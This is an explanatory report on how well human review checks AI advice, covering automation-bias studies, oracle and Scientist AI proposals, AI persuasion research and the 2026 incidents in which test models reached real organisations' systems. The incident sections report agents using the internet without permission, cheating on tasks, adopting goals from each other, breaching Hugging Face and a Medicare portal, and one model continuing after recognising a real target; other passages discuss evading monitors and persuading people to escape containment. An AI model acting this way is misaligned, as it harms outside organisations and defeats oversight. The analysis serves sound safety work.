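Experience and warnings do not always stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, some of them experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow its mistakes on hard cases. Average performance can therefore improve even when the remaining mistakes are the ones people are least able to catch.

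*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar trade-off in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI, so whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong.

### Language models in clinics

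*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models' fluent, confident wording could make automation bias worse. The review calls this plausible but reports none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a later simulation in breast imaging, gave trainee doctors a numerical risk estimate and a written interpretation attributed to AI. In one condition the interpretation was wrong, and the researchers counted any response that matched it as automation bias. This measure also counts trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. Separating the AI's influence from ordinary error requires a comparison with unaided answers, like the one in the aneurysm study.

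#### Harmful recommendations in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a language model built into the electronic records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records afterwards.

The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases. But the panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, or 7.8 per cent, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final records. The clinicians kept out the other 48, about 42 per cent.

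That figure may overstate how well clinicians reviewed the model's advice. They left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of all consultations, so some harmful recommendations may have stayed out because the clinician ignored the model without spotting the error. But ignoring the model also deprives patients of its help. In 118 consultations, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that was fully removed in the final notes.

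The tool may well have done more good than harm, given the respective counts of 118 and 67. Those counts do not show how serious each risk was or whether any patient suffered, and the researchers want prospective trials to find out. They also worry that clinicians take up harmful and helpful outputs at different rates. About one consultation in 22 ended with a harmful recommendation in the record, even though the tool's 99 per cent match with guidelines would look excellent in a maker's documents.

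#### When doctors kept to their own view

Other studies suggest that doctors do not simply copy a language model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA assisted some consultations. A classifier trained to tell apart the doctors' notes from the two groups did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

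The trial is good evidence that the chatbot did not noticeably change what doctors wrote. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch an error, because it included no planted errors. Notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors were going to write anyway.

Doctors can also give too little weight to correct advice. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* summarises an earlier trial with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone did better than they did. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, the model improved physicians' performance, but physicians using it still did not beat the model alone. A reviewer who rejects correct advice also causes harm, which a count of caught errors does not include.

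In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, most said that responsibility for decisions stayed with the physician, and one said of an AI's answer, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision." Most had also noticed false statements or invented references, though interviews can't reveal the errors they missed. Three described cases in which the output had come close to influencing them strongly.

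The trainees' view of responsibility fits the exemption, which makes the doctor the main safeguard because the FDA does not check the product as a device. It fits less well with Hsu's principle that responsibility should go with capability, because only the maker can correct the model. The four criteria do not determine whether the doctor or the maker must compensate a patient.

### First opinions and explanations

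One possible remedy is to have doctors record an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. A hospital can then count how often they switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *Physician clinical decision modification* studied whether physicians change an initial decision after getting AI advice.

The clinicians in Kenya wrote initial notes that they could then amend, which is close to recording a first opinion, but 67 harmful recommendations still reached the final records. Writing something down first may make people more careful, but it does not stop them from changing a correct answer afterwards.

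A first opinion also takes up much of the time AI was supposed to save. If judging a case from scratch takes six minutes, 10,000 cases take 1,000 hours. An organisation could instead ask for first opinions on a random 200 cases, which takes 20 hours and shows roughly how much the advice changes its staff's judgments. The FDA's discussion paper includes a related method called shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real cases but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care, so their decisions provide an unaided baseline.

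Explanations are another remedy, and the fourth criterion relies on them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that a model's plain-language explanation can help a physician understand and verify a diagnosis, and sets out to compare explanation formats. But *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

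This evidence counts against the exemption but does not refute it, because the FDA asks software makers to provide more than the model's reasons. A note that the last kidney test is eight months old gives the doctor a fact to check, while an explanation of why the drug is suitable mainly encourages her to agree. The 2026 version of the FDA's guidance also advises makers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overload, which should make such facts easier to find.

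### How many errors pass review

The effect of review on errors depends on two shares. Let *e* be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, and *d* the share of those wrong proposals that reviewers catch. The share of all proposals that are both wrong and released is then:

*e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a bank's AI makes 10,000 proposals a day, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Each day the AI makes 200 mistakes, the reviewers stop 120, and the bank carries out the other 80. The AI has no access to the payment system, and a person has approved each of those 80 actions.

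At three minutes per proposal, the review takes 500 staff-hours. That is about 63 people working eight-hour days, or a little over four hours for each mistake they stop. At four seconds per proposal, the pace of the finance officer with 300 payments, it would take about 11 hours, but few people would expect it to catch 60 per cent of the mistakes.

The table holds the number of mistakes at 200 and varies only the catch rate. For the radiologists, the catch rate is the share of ratings that were correct when the suggestion was wrong.

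| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Wrong actions released per day |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8% | Inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment | 160 |
| 24.8% | Moderately experienced radiologists | 150 |
| 42% | Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics | 117 |
| 45.5% | Very experienced radiologists | 109 |
| 60% | Assumed above | 80 |
| 95% | Assumed | 10 |

These rates come from different tasks, so the table is not a forecast for any bank. It does show that 60 per cent is a fairly generous assumption compared with these studies' results.

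Reducing the AI's mistakes can help as much as improving the review. With a 60 per cent catch rate, halving *e* to 1 per cent cuts the released mistakes from 80 to 40 a day, as would raising *d* to 80 per cent. But *e* and *d* may not be independent. The nuclear regulators warned that people who supervise a reliable system may stop monitoring it. If *e* falls to 1 per cent but the reviewers relax and *d* falls to 20 per cent, the bank still releases 80 wrong actions a day.

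Checking fewer proposals more carefully may be a better use of the time. Suppose an independent program uses the bank's own records to pick out the riskiest 1,000 proposals, which contain 160 of the 200 mistakes. If reviewers still spend three minutes on each proposal and catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, they stop 96 in 50 hours. The bank releases 104 wrong actions instead of 80, but the review takes a tenth of the time. The bank could then use some of the other 450 hours to give each risky case ten minutes, or to find out why the AI makes the mistakes.

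The formula leaves out two kinds of harm. First, reviewers may reject correct proposals. If they wrongly block 1 per cent of the 9,800 good ones, 98 customers a day have a valid payment delayed. Second, someone may fail to act because the software did not prompt them, which the FDA calls an error of omission. If the AI never flags a suspicious transfer, the reviewer receives no proposal to check.

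### From clinicians to bank staff and plant operators

The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion probably carries over to other work. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and only later found it in clinical decision support. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The review for sonographers warns that its evidence comes from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and that applying it even to ultrasound is an extrapolation. Applying it to a credit office or a waterworks would be a larger extrapolation.

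Bank staff may do better than the radiologists where they can check a fact. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. A finance officer can check the warehouse's records to see whether goods arrived. A loan officer deciding whether a restaurant will survive another two years has no such record, much like a radiologist judging a shadow on a mammogram. A bank should therefore expect its staff to catch more wrong account numbers than wrong credit recommendations, given the same time for each.

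Other differences make the bank's job harder. In the Dratsch experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had frequent chances to notice a problem. At an error rate of 2 per cent, an officer sees on average 49 correct proposals for every wrong one. The radiologists were also specialists, and less experienced people did worse in both imaging studies.

The FDA assumes that someone making an urgent decision cannot review the basis for advice, and that assumption should also apply to a plant operator with 30 seconds to respond to an alarm. The operator who sets the chlorine dose has more time, but it helps only if she can see another measurement and checks the recommendation against it.

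A firm can measure its own catch rate rather than borrow one from radiology. A bank could plant 100 wrong payment instructions among the genuine ones over several weeks and set the payment program to block any of them that an officer approves. If officers catch 60, the true rate is probably between about 50 and 70 per cent, at least for the kinds of mistake the bank planted. An examiner would learn more from that result than from a policy stating that a person reviews every payment. A waterworks would need to run the test on a simulator, so that no planted dose could reach the pump.

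## Proposals to limit highly capable AI to answering questions

Some researchers have proposed that AI far more capable than people be limited to answering questions. This is the most ambitious version of the advisory role, because the AI might be right about things that no human expert understands. Software that advises doctors, by comparison, covers a narrow subject, and a specialist can often check its recommendations.

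### Oracles and tools

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. Its starting concern is that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. An Oracle's goals could also be flawed, so the paper analyses ways of controlling it and finds considerable challenges even in this narrow approach.

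In the same year Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a group of AI safety researchers in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. He said a tool and an agent both first calculate which action does best on some measure. The tool then displays that action, while the agent carries it out. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software and leave out the execution.

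In the payment example, this is the difference between the memo and direct execution. Beyond this architectural separation, Karnofsky claimed that a tool would have no aims and therefore no reason to deceive anyone, whereas he understood an Oracle to be a confined agent with aims that its keepers hoped to frustrate. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classed such tools as a kind of Oracle that plans but does not modify itself. Whether a system has aims of its own affects how much protection people need, since a system that does might use its answers to escape confinement.

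### What a Scientist AI would compute

Karnofsky expected highly capable AI to work as a tool by default. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is less confident because of how companies now train AI. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, then learn from rewards for answers people approve of. Bengio argues that the first stage can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and the second can teach it to influence people.

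In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to AI agents. Its world model generates theories that explain the data. Its other part uses those theories to calculate the probability that an answer is true, given the question and its context.

Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry, and the inspection data fit two theories (the numbers are invented). Light corrosion has a probability of 80 per cent, and the bridge would then hold with 99 per cent probability. Deep corrosion has a probability of 20 per cent, and the bridge would then hold with 60 per cent probability. The answer combines them:

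(0.80 × 0.99) + (0.20 × 0.60) = 0.912

A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 99 per cent, whereas the Scientist AI reports 91 per cent. The engineer may well decide to keep the lorry off.

Bengio and his co-authors foresee three uses for the Scientist AI: helping scientists with research, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on AI agents. As a guardrail, it estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and a program blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This resembles the rule-release design. If nobody looks at the estimate before the program releases the action, the Scientist AI is in an executing role, even though it has only answered a question.

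### Why its designers expect it to have no goals

LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, says agency consists of affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Architectural separation limits only affordances. LawZero wants to limit goal-directedness as well, so that it can increase intelligence safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe two measures for limiting a highly capable AI to answering questions. The first, contextualisation, changes the training data. If a bank's chief executive announces that the bank is sound, the data record that she said so, and whether the bank is sound remains a separate unknown. The AI can then learn that executives say such things to reassure depositors without learning to say them itself.

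The second measure, consequence invariance, restricts training. Nothing that happens after people use the AI's predictions may influence which version the developers train or keep. A company that followed the ordinary commercial practice of trying two versions on its customers and keeping the one that led to more sales would break this rule.

The paper then argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. It considers harms that would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. In simplified form, the result is:

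probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among candidates that score about equally well in training, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

For example, suppose a harmful plan needs 40 separate underestimates, and a candidate has an even chance of making each one. If the chances are independent, about one candidate in a trillion makes all 40. Even if training made such candidates a thousand times more common, they would be only about one in a billion. But this result depends heavily on independence. If a single mistaken belief about a chemical lowered all 40 estimates together, *R* could be far larger.

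Bengio and colleagues give reasons why both numbers should be small, but they do not prove how small the numbers are for a real system. They specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished method for it. Their analysis also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through manipulated questions or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

The work was still at an early stage in mid-2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper on 2 July, describes a formal argument based on assumptions that proposed experiments would test. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

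### Two meanings of "adequate"

People who ask whether it is enough to limit an AI to answering questions may want to know either whether this limit stops ordinary errors from taking effect, or whether it prevents a catastrophe caused by a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend.

Separation helps with ordinary errors as it does at a bank, where the harm depends on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. The mathematical argument for the Scientist AI does not help with such errors. If the waterworks' river sensor clogs, an honest predictor could report a 95 per cent chance that yesterday's dose is still enough, and the plant would add too little chlorine.

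A system with unintended aims could choose which answers to falsify and when. Keeping it separate from the systems that execute would prevent it from sending a payment or opening a valve directly, but it could still try to get a person to do it. The 2026 breaches involved agents with tools, so they are poor evidence about a system that has none.

The three main objections to question-answering AI bear on these two problems differently.

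### Advice changes the world through the people who follow it

Even honest advice can cause harm if enough people follow it. A navigation app that recommends the same side street to 1,000 drivers can cause a traffic jam there without controlling any of the cars.

A prediction can also change the event it is about. Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5 per cent, depositors stay calm and the true risk is 5 per cent. If it publishes 60 per cent, many withdraw their money and the true risk becomes 60 per cent. Either prediction would be accurate, but publishing the second could cause the bank to fail.

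Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the AI could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. This would avoid the loop, but the AI's figure could become wrong once depositors read it. Under the 2026 paper's proposal, the AI predicts the effects of its own answers, and separate code chooses between self-consistent predictions using explicit, audited criteria. Whoever writes those criteria helps decide whether the bank survives, and should have to answer for that choice.

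#### How persuasive text can be

The more serious objection is that an AI could manipulate people into doing what it cannot do itself. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI can change people's minds in a text conversation. The study, which first appeared in June 2026 with support from the UK AI Security Institute, includes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

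In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of persuader they had. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The researchers gave most of the human persuaders help or incentives. The best in each expert group could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the policy positions. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

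| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
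| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use an average across experiments. Before coaching, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points on the last row's measure.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

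The fourth experiment measured an action by letting people who had talked to an AI or a canvasser give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation.

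#### What the results mean for a contained AI

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to argue for a policy or a charity, not for its own release. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about decisions with little at stake. If an AI asked an engineer for a password, the engineer would have rules to follow and a job to lose, and could ask a colleague. The participants had no such protection, so the study probably makes persuasion look easier than it would be in a well-run firm.

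The fact that the effects fade is less reassuring. A lasting change of opinion matters in an election, but to get a credential, an AI would need to persuade one person for only a few minutes.

The study also suggests that a firm could contain the answers themselves by limiting how much an AI writes and how quickly, which would remove much of its advantage over human persuaders. But an AI with these limits was still about as persuasive as the coached elite debaters were on average, and a 50-word limit could make a complicated answer harder to check.

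Bengio and Karnofsky would reply that a system without aims has no reason to manipulate anyone. If they are right, its persuasive ability matters much less, although people could still use it to manipulate others. Their reply depends on whether developers can build such a system, which the study does not address.

### Reviewers may be unable to judge the advice

Human review protects people only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen reports a warning from Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Oracle paper, that an AI's summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. Branwen adds that people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, a problem known as automation bias.

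One reply is that some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can be practically impossible, but a computer can check them instantly by multiplying them. A new drug is harder to check. Researchers can test it in animals and then in patients, but nobody can quickly find out whether it causes cancer after 20 years.

Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the Oracle paper, has suggested checking a random sample of answers very thoroughly, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. This works well for ordinary errors, since if 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about four of them. But a system that misleads people only when it matters most would be hard to catch this way. If three of the 10,000 answers are deliberately false, the same sample has only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them.

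The Scientist AI is supposed to make its reasoning easier to inspect. Before answering a difficult question, it would write out intermediate statements and assign each a probability. For the bridge, one such statement might be that water has reached the steel inside the concrete. The engineer could drill into the concrete to check, even if she could not reproduce the whole calculation. Bengio and colleagues add that if an explanation sounded plausible but did not support its conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalise the inconsistency.

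This is more useful than a fluent justification because it gives the reviewer separate facts to test. But the authors acknowledge that the AI might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that they have not fully solved how to get a model to reveal what it knows. A reviewer might also find it easy to check each of 500 statements but very hard to judge whether together they justify building a new kind of reactor.

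### Systems that act are more useful

Even if a question-answering AI were safe, firms might not keep it limited to answering questions. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools commercially because human review slows the work down. Suppose a firm takes ten minutes to process an invoice, including three minutes for the finance officer's check. Even if AI reduced the other seven minutes to nothing, the firm could process invoices only 3.3 times as fast. Any further gain would require shortening or removing the check.

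Branwen also thinks human involvement can stop being helpful. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as teams, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. He says that by around 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess has clear rules and a definite winner, though, so the example applies better to sending routine payments than to deciding who should get a mortgage.

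His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can do. This does not show that every capable system needs freedom to act in the outside world. Developers can train a large model on fixed data and then decide whether to add a separate program that acts on its predictions.

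Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the pressure he describes. Consistent with his account, several retail trading platforms began letting customers connect agents in 2026, within a few months of each other. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI laboratories are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

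The AI's advice could also add to the pressure to let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan will consider all the resources its controller has, including the AI itself. If a retailer asks for the cheapest way to run its warehouse, the answer may be to connect the AI to the ordering system and let it buy stock. The AI would not have deceived anyone or exceeded its permissions, but following its advice would end the separation between the AI and the systems that execute.

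A user could also turn a question-answering system into an agent without the maker's help. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that someone could ask the Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, act on the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could run that loop continuously. They proposed guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent this.

In 2012, Karnofsky answered a similar objection, that developers would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore safety theory as well, and that the remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Bengio and his co-authors accept that competition favours agents and think that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope countries would be more willing to coordinate if they could get most of the benefits of AI from safer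 systems.

This reply concedes much of the objection, since a safe design does not stop a competitor from choosing another one. LawZero also says it is researching agentic extensions, or systems that act, in which separate, auditable code uses the tools and a guardrail withholds anything too risky. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch while the Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. The paper recommends combining those forecasts with independent verification and operational controls, because a trustworthy predictor is only one part of a safe system.

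Suppose a system automatically installs any patch with an estimated risk of harm below 1 per cent, and one of them shuts down a hospital's records. An estimate of 0.5 per cent for that patch may still have been correct, since about one in 200 patches with that estimate would be expected to cause harm. The hospital would need to ask who set the limit at 1 per cent, and whether that person had allowed for the number of patches the system would install in a year.

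## Who answered for the AI test environment failures of 2026

AI companies test how well a new model can break into computer systems before they decide how to release it. They usually give it practice targets inside a sandbox to keep its actions from affecting anyone outside. In 2026, models from four companies reached real organisations' systems from tests that their developers had meant to be closed or limited.

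In July, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. A Meta model also reached external systems from a test.

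These models had tools and instructions to use them, so the failures are poor evidence about an AI that only gives advice. But they show what happens to accountability when a developer wrongly believes that its AI cannot reach the outside world. A bank makes the same kind of claim when it tells an examiner that its invoice AI has no technical means to pay anyone.

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with a third, in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website.

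| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the intrusion | 11 July | April, for the earliest | 19 June |
| Who first noticed it | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
| When the developer told those affected | By 21 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Developer's explanation | Misaligned models, missing safeguards and slow escalation | Mainly a misunderstanding with a contractor | Models "took actions we did not intend" |
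| Known harm | Limited private data and credentials taken | Several hundred database rows and some credentials taken | Non-public files opened, no sign of access to patient records |
| What the developer offered | Help with the investigation, and access to its models for defence | Help with repairs | A briefing and evidence, and later a public apology |

### The warnings OpenAI had before the breach

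Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials after an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, security staff opened an incident, closed the access they knew about and let testing resume. The leaders responsible for that response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, three days before they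 got into Hugging Face's systems.

The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Knight Capital also overlooked warnings before its 2012 loss.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

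OpenAI blamed both its models and itself. It said the models cheated on their tasks, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible and adopted goals from one another. It also said it had left out safeguards that its customers' products have and had responded poorly to early warnings. Blaming the models comes close to blaming the company, because OpenAI trained them and says its training reinforced some of the cheating.

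Besides helping Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted access to the main model involved and delayed some training. It now requires the monitoring software for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules make particular people responsible for stopping a dangerous test, but they came too late to help in May.

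Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their assignment therefore left out the late-May warning and the decision to resume testing after 5 July. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those two events.

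### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

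In the most serious incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, code that a model had written ran on 15 outside systems and took a security company's credentials.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, but neither company knew this. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model.

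That explanation is fair but incomplete. A model that believes every target is fictional has little reason to stop, but the oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest stopped when it realised this, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about model behaviour from three isolated incidents.

Anthropic chose not to divide the blame with Irregular, and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This helps the affected organisations, because they have one company to deal with, but it does not settle which firm should have checked the connection beforehand. Anthropic says both could have done more, which suggests that neither had clearly taken on that check.

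Before the tests began, someone could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine. That would have been easier than finding the damage afterwards. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six of them involved the incidents. If it had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on its suppliers. It was discussing an independent review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

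### How Anthropic contains its products

In May, two months before it discovered these incidents, Anthropic had published an engineering post, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company applies defences in three places:

- **The environment.** Sandboxes, separate virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic limit what the AI can reach.
- **The model.** Training, instructions and automatic classifiers influence what the AI tends to do.
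- **Outside content.** Limits on tools, and checks on what they return, reduce the chance that a web page or document will mislead the AI.

Anthropic's principle is to design limits on the environment first and then steer the model's behaviour, because every defence based on the model's behaviour sometimes fails. In one of its coding products, for example, an automatic check misses about 17 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions. Claude followed them in 24 of 25 attempts because they seemed to come from a legitimate user. Anthropic says only limits on the environment would have stopped this attack.

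It is also sceptical of relying on human approval. Users of the coding product approved about 93 per cent of the actions it asked permission for, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as requests multiplied. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most of the actions may have been harmless. Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox where the AI can work without asking, which reduced permission requests by 84 per cent. It also published the sandbox's code so outsiders can inspect the boundary.

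The limits on the environment have failed too. In the cases Anthropic describes, widely used isolation software worked, but parts the company had built itself failed. One custom component correctly allowed traffic to an approved destination, but someone could also use that destination to take data out. An examiner could make a similar mistake by confirming that an AI connects only to approved systems without checking what it can do on each of them.

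Isolating an AI system can also make its actions harder to check. Business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where one Anthropic product ran. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The post was about products, but the July incidents happened in tests, which Anthropic runs without some of its product safeguards to measure what the model can do. That made the limits on the test environment even more important, yet the environment had an open internet connection. Anthropic had written carefully about containment but had not known that its own was incomplete. It now says that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in.

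### The Medicare files and the delay in reporting them

The statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, gives researchers aggregated figures. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the portal's restrictions and opened non-public files. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

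Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in telling the government about the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Documents released to parliament in November show what happened during the delay. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
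|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |
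| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days. It also sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which helps explain why the message took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, travelled from the US to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to share partial information early. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email.

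Anthropic notified the organisations it affected three days after identifying its incidents, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording this one. OpenAI had a bigger task, since it was reviewing billions of runs and has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents. But Services Australia could have started repairing the portal in August, before OpenAI understood every detail.

The review also shows how expensive it can be to lose track of what an AI can reach. The accountability argument for containment depends on knowing this in advance, but OpenAI has had to work it out afterwards. It says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents.

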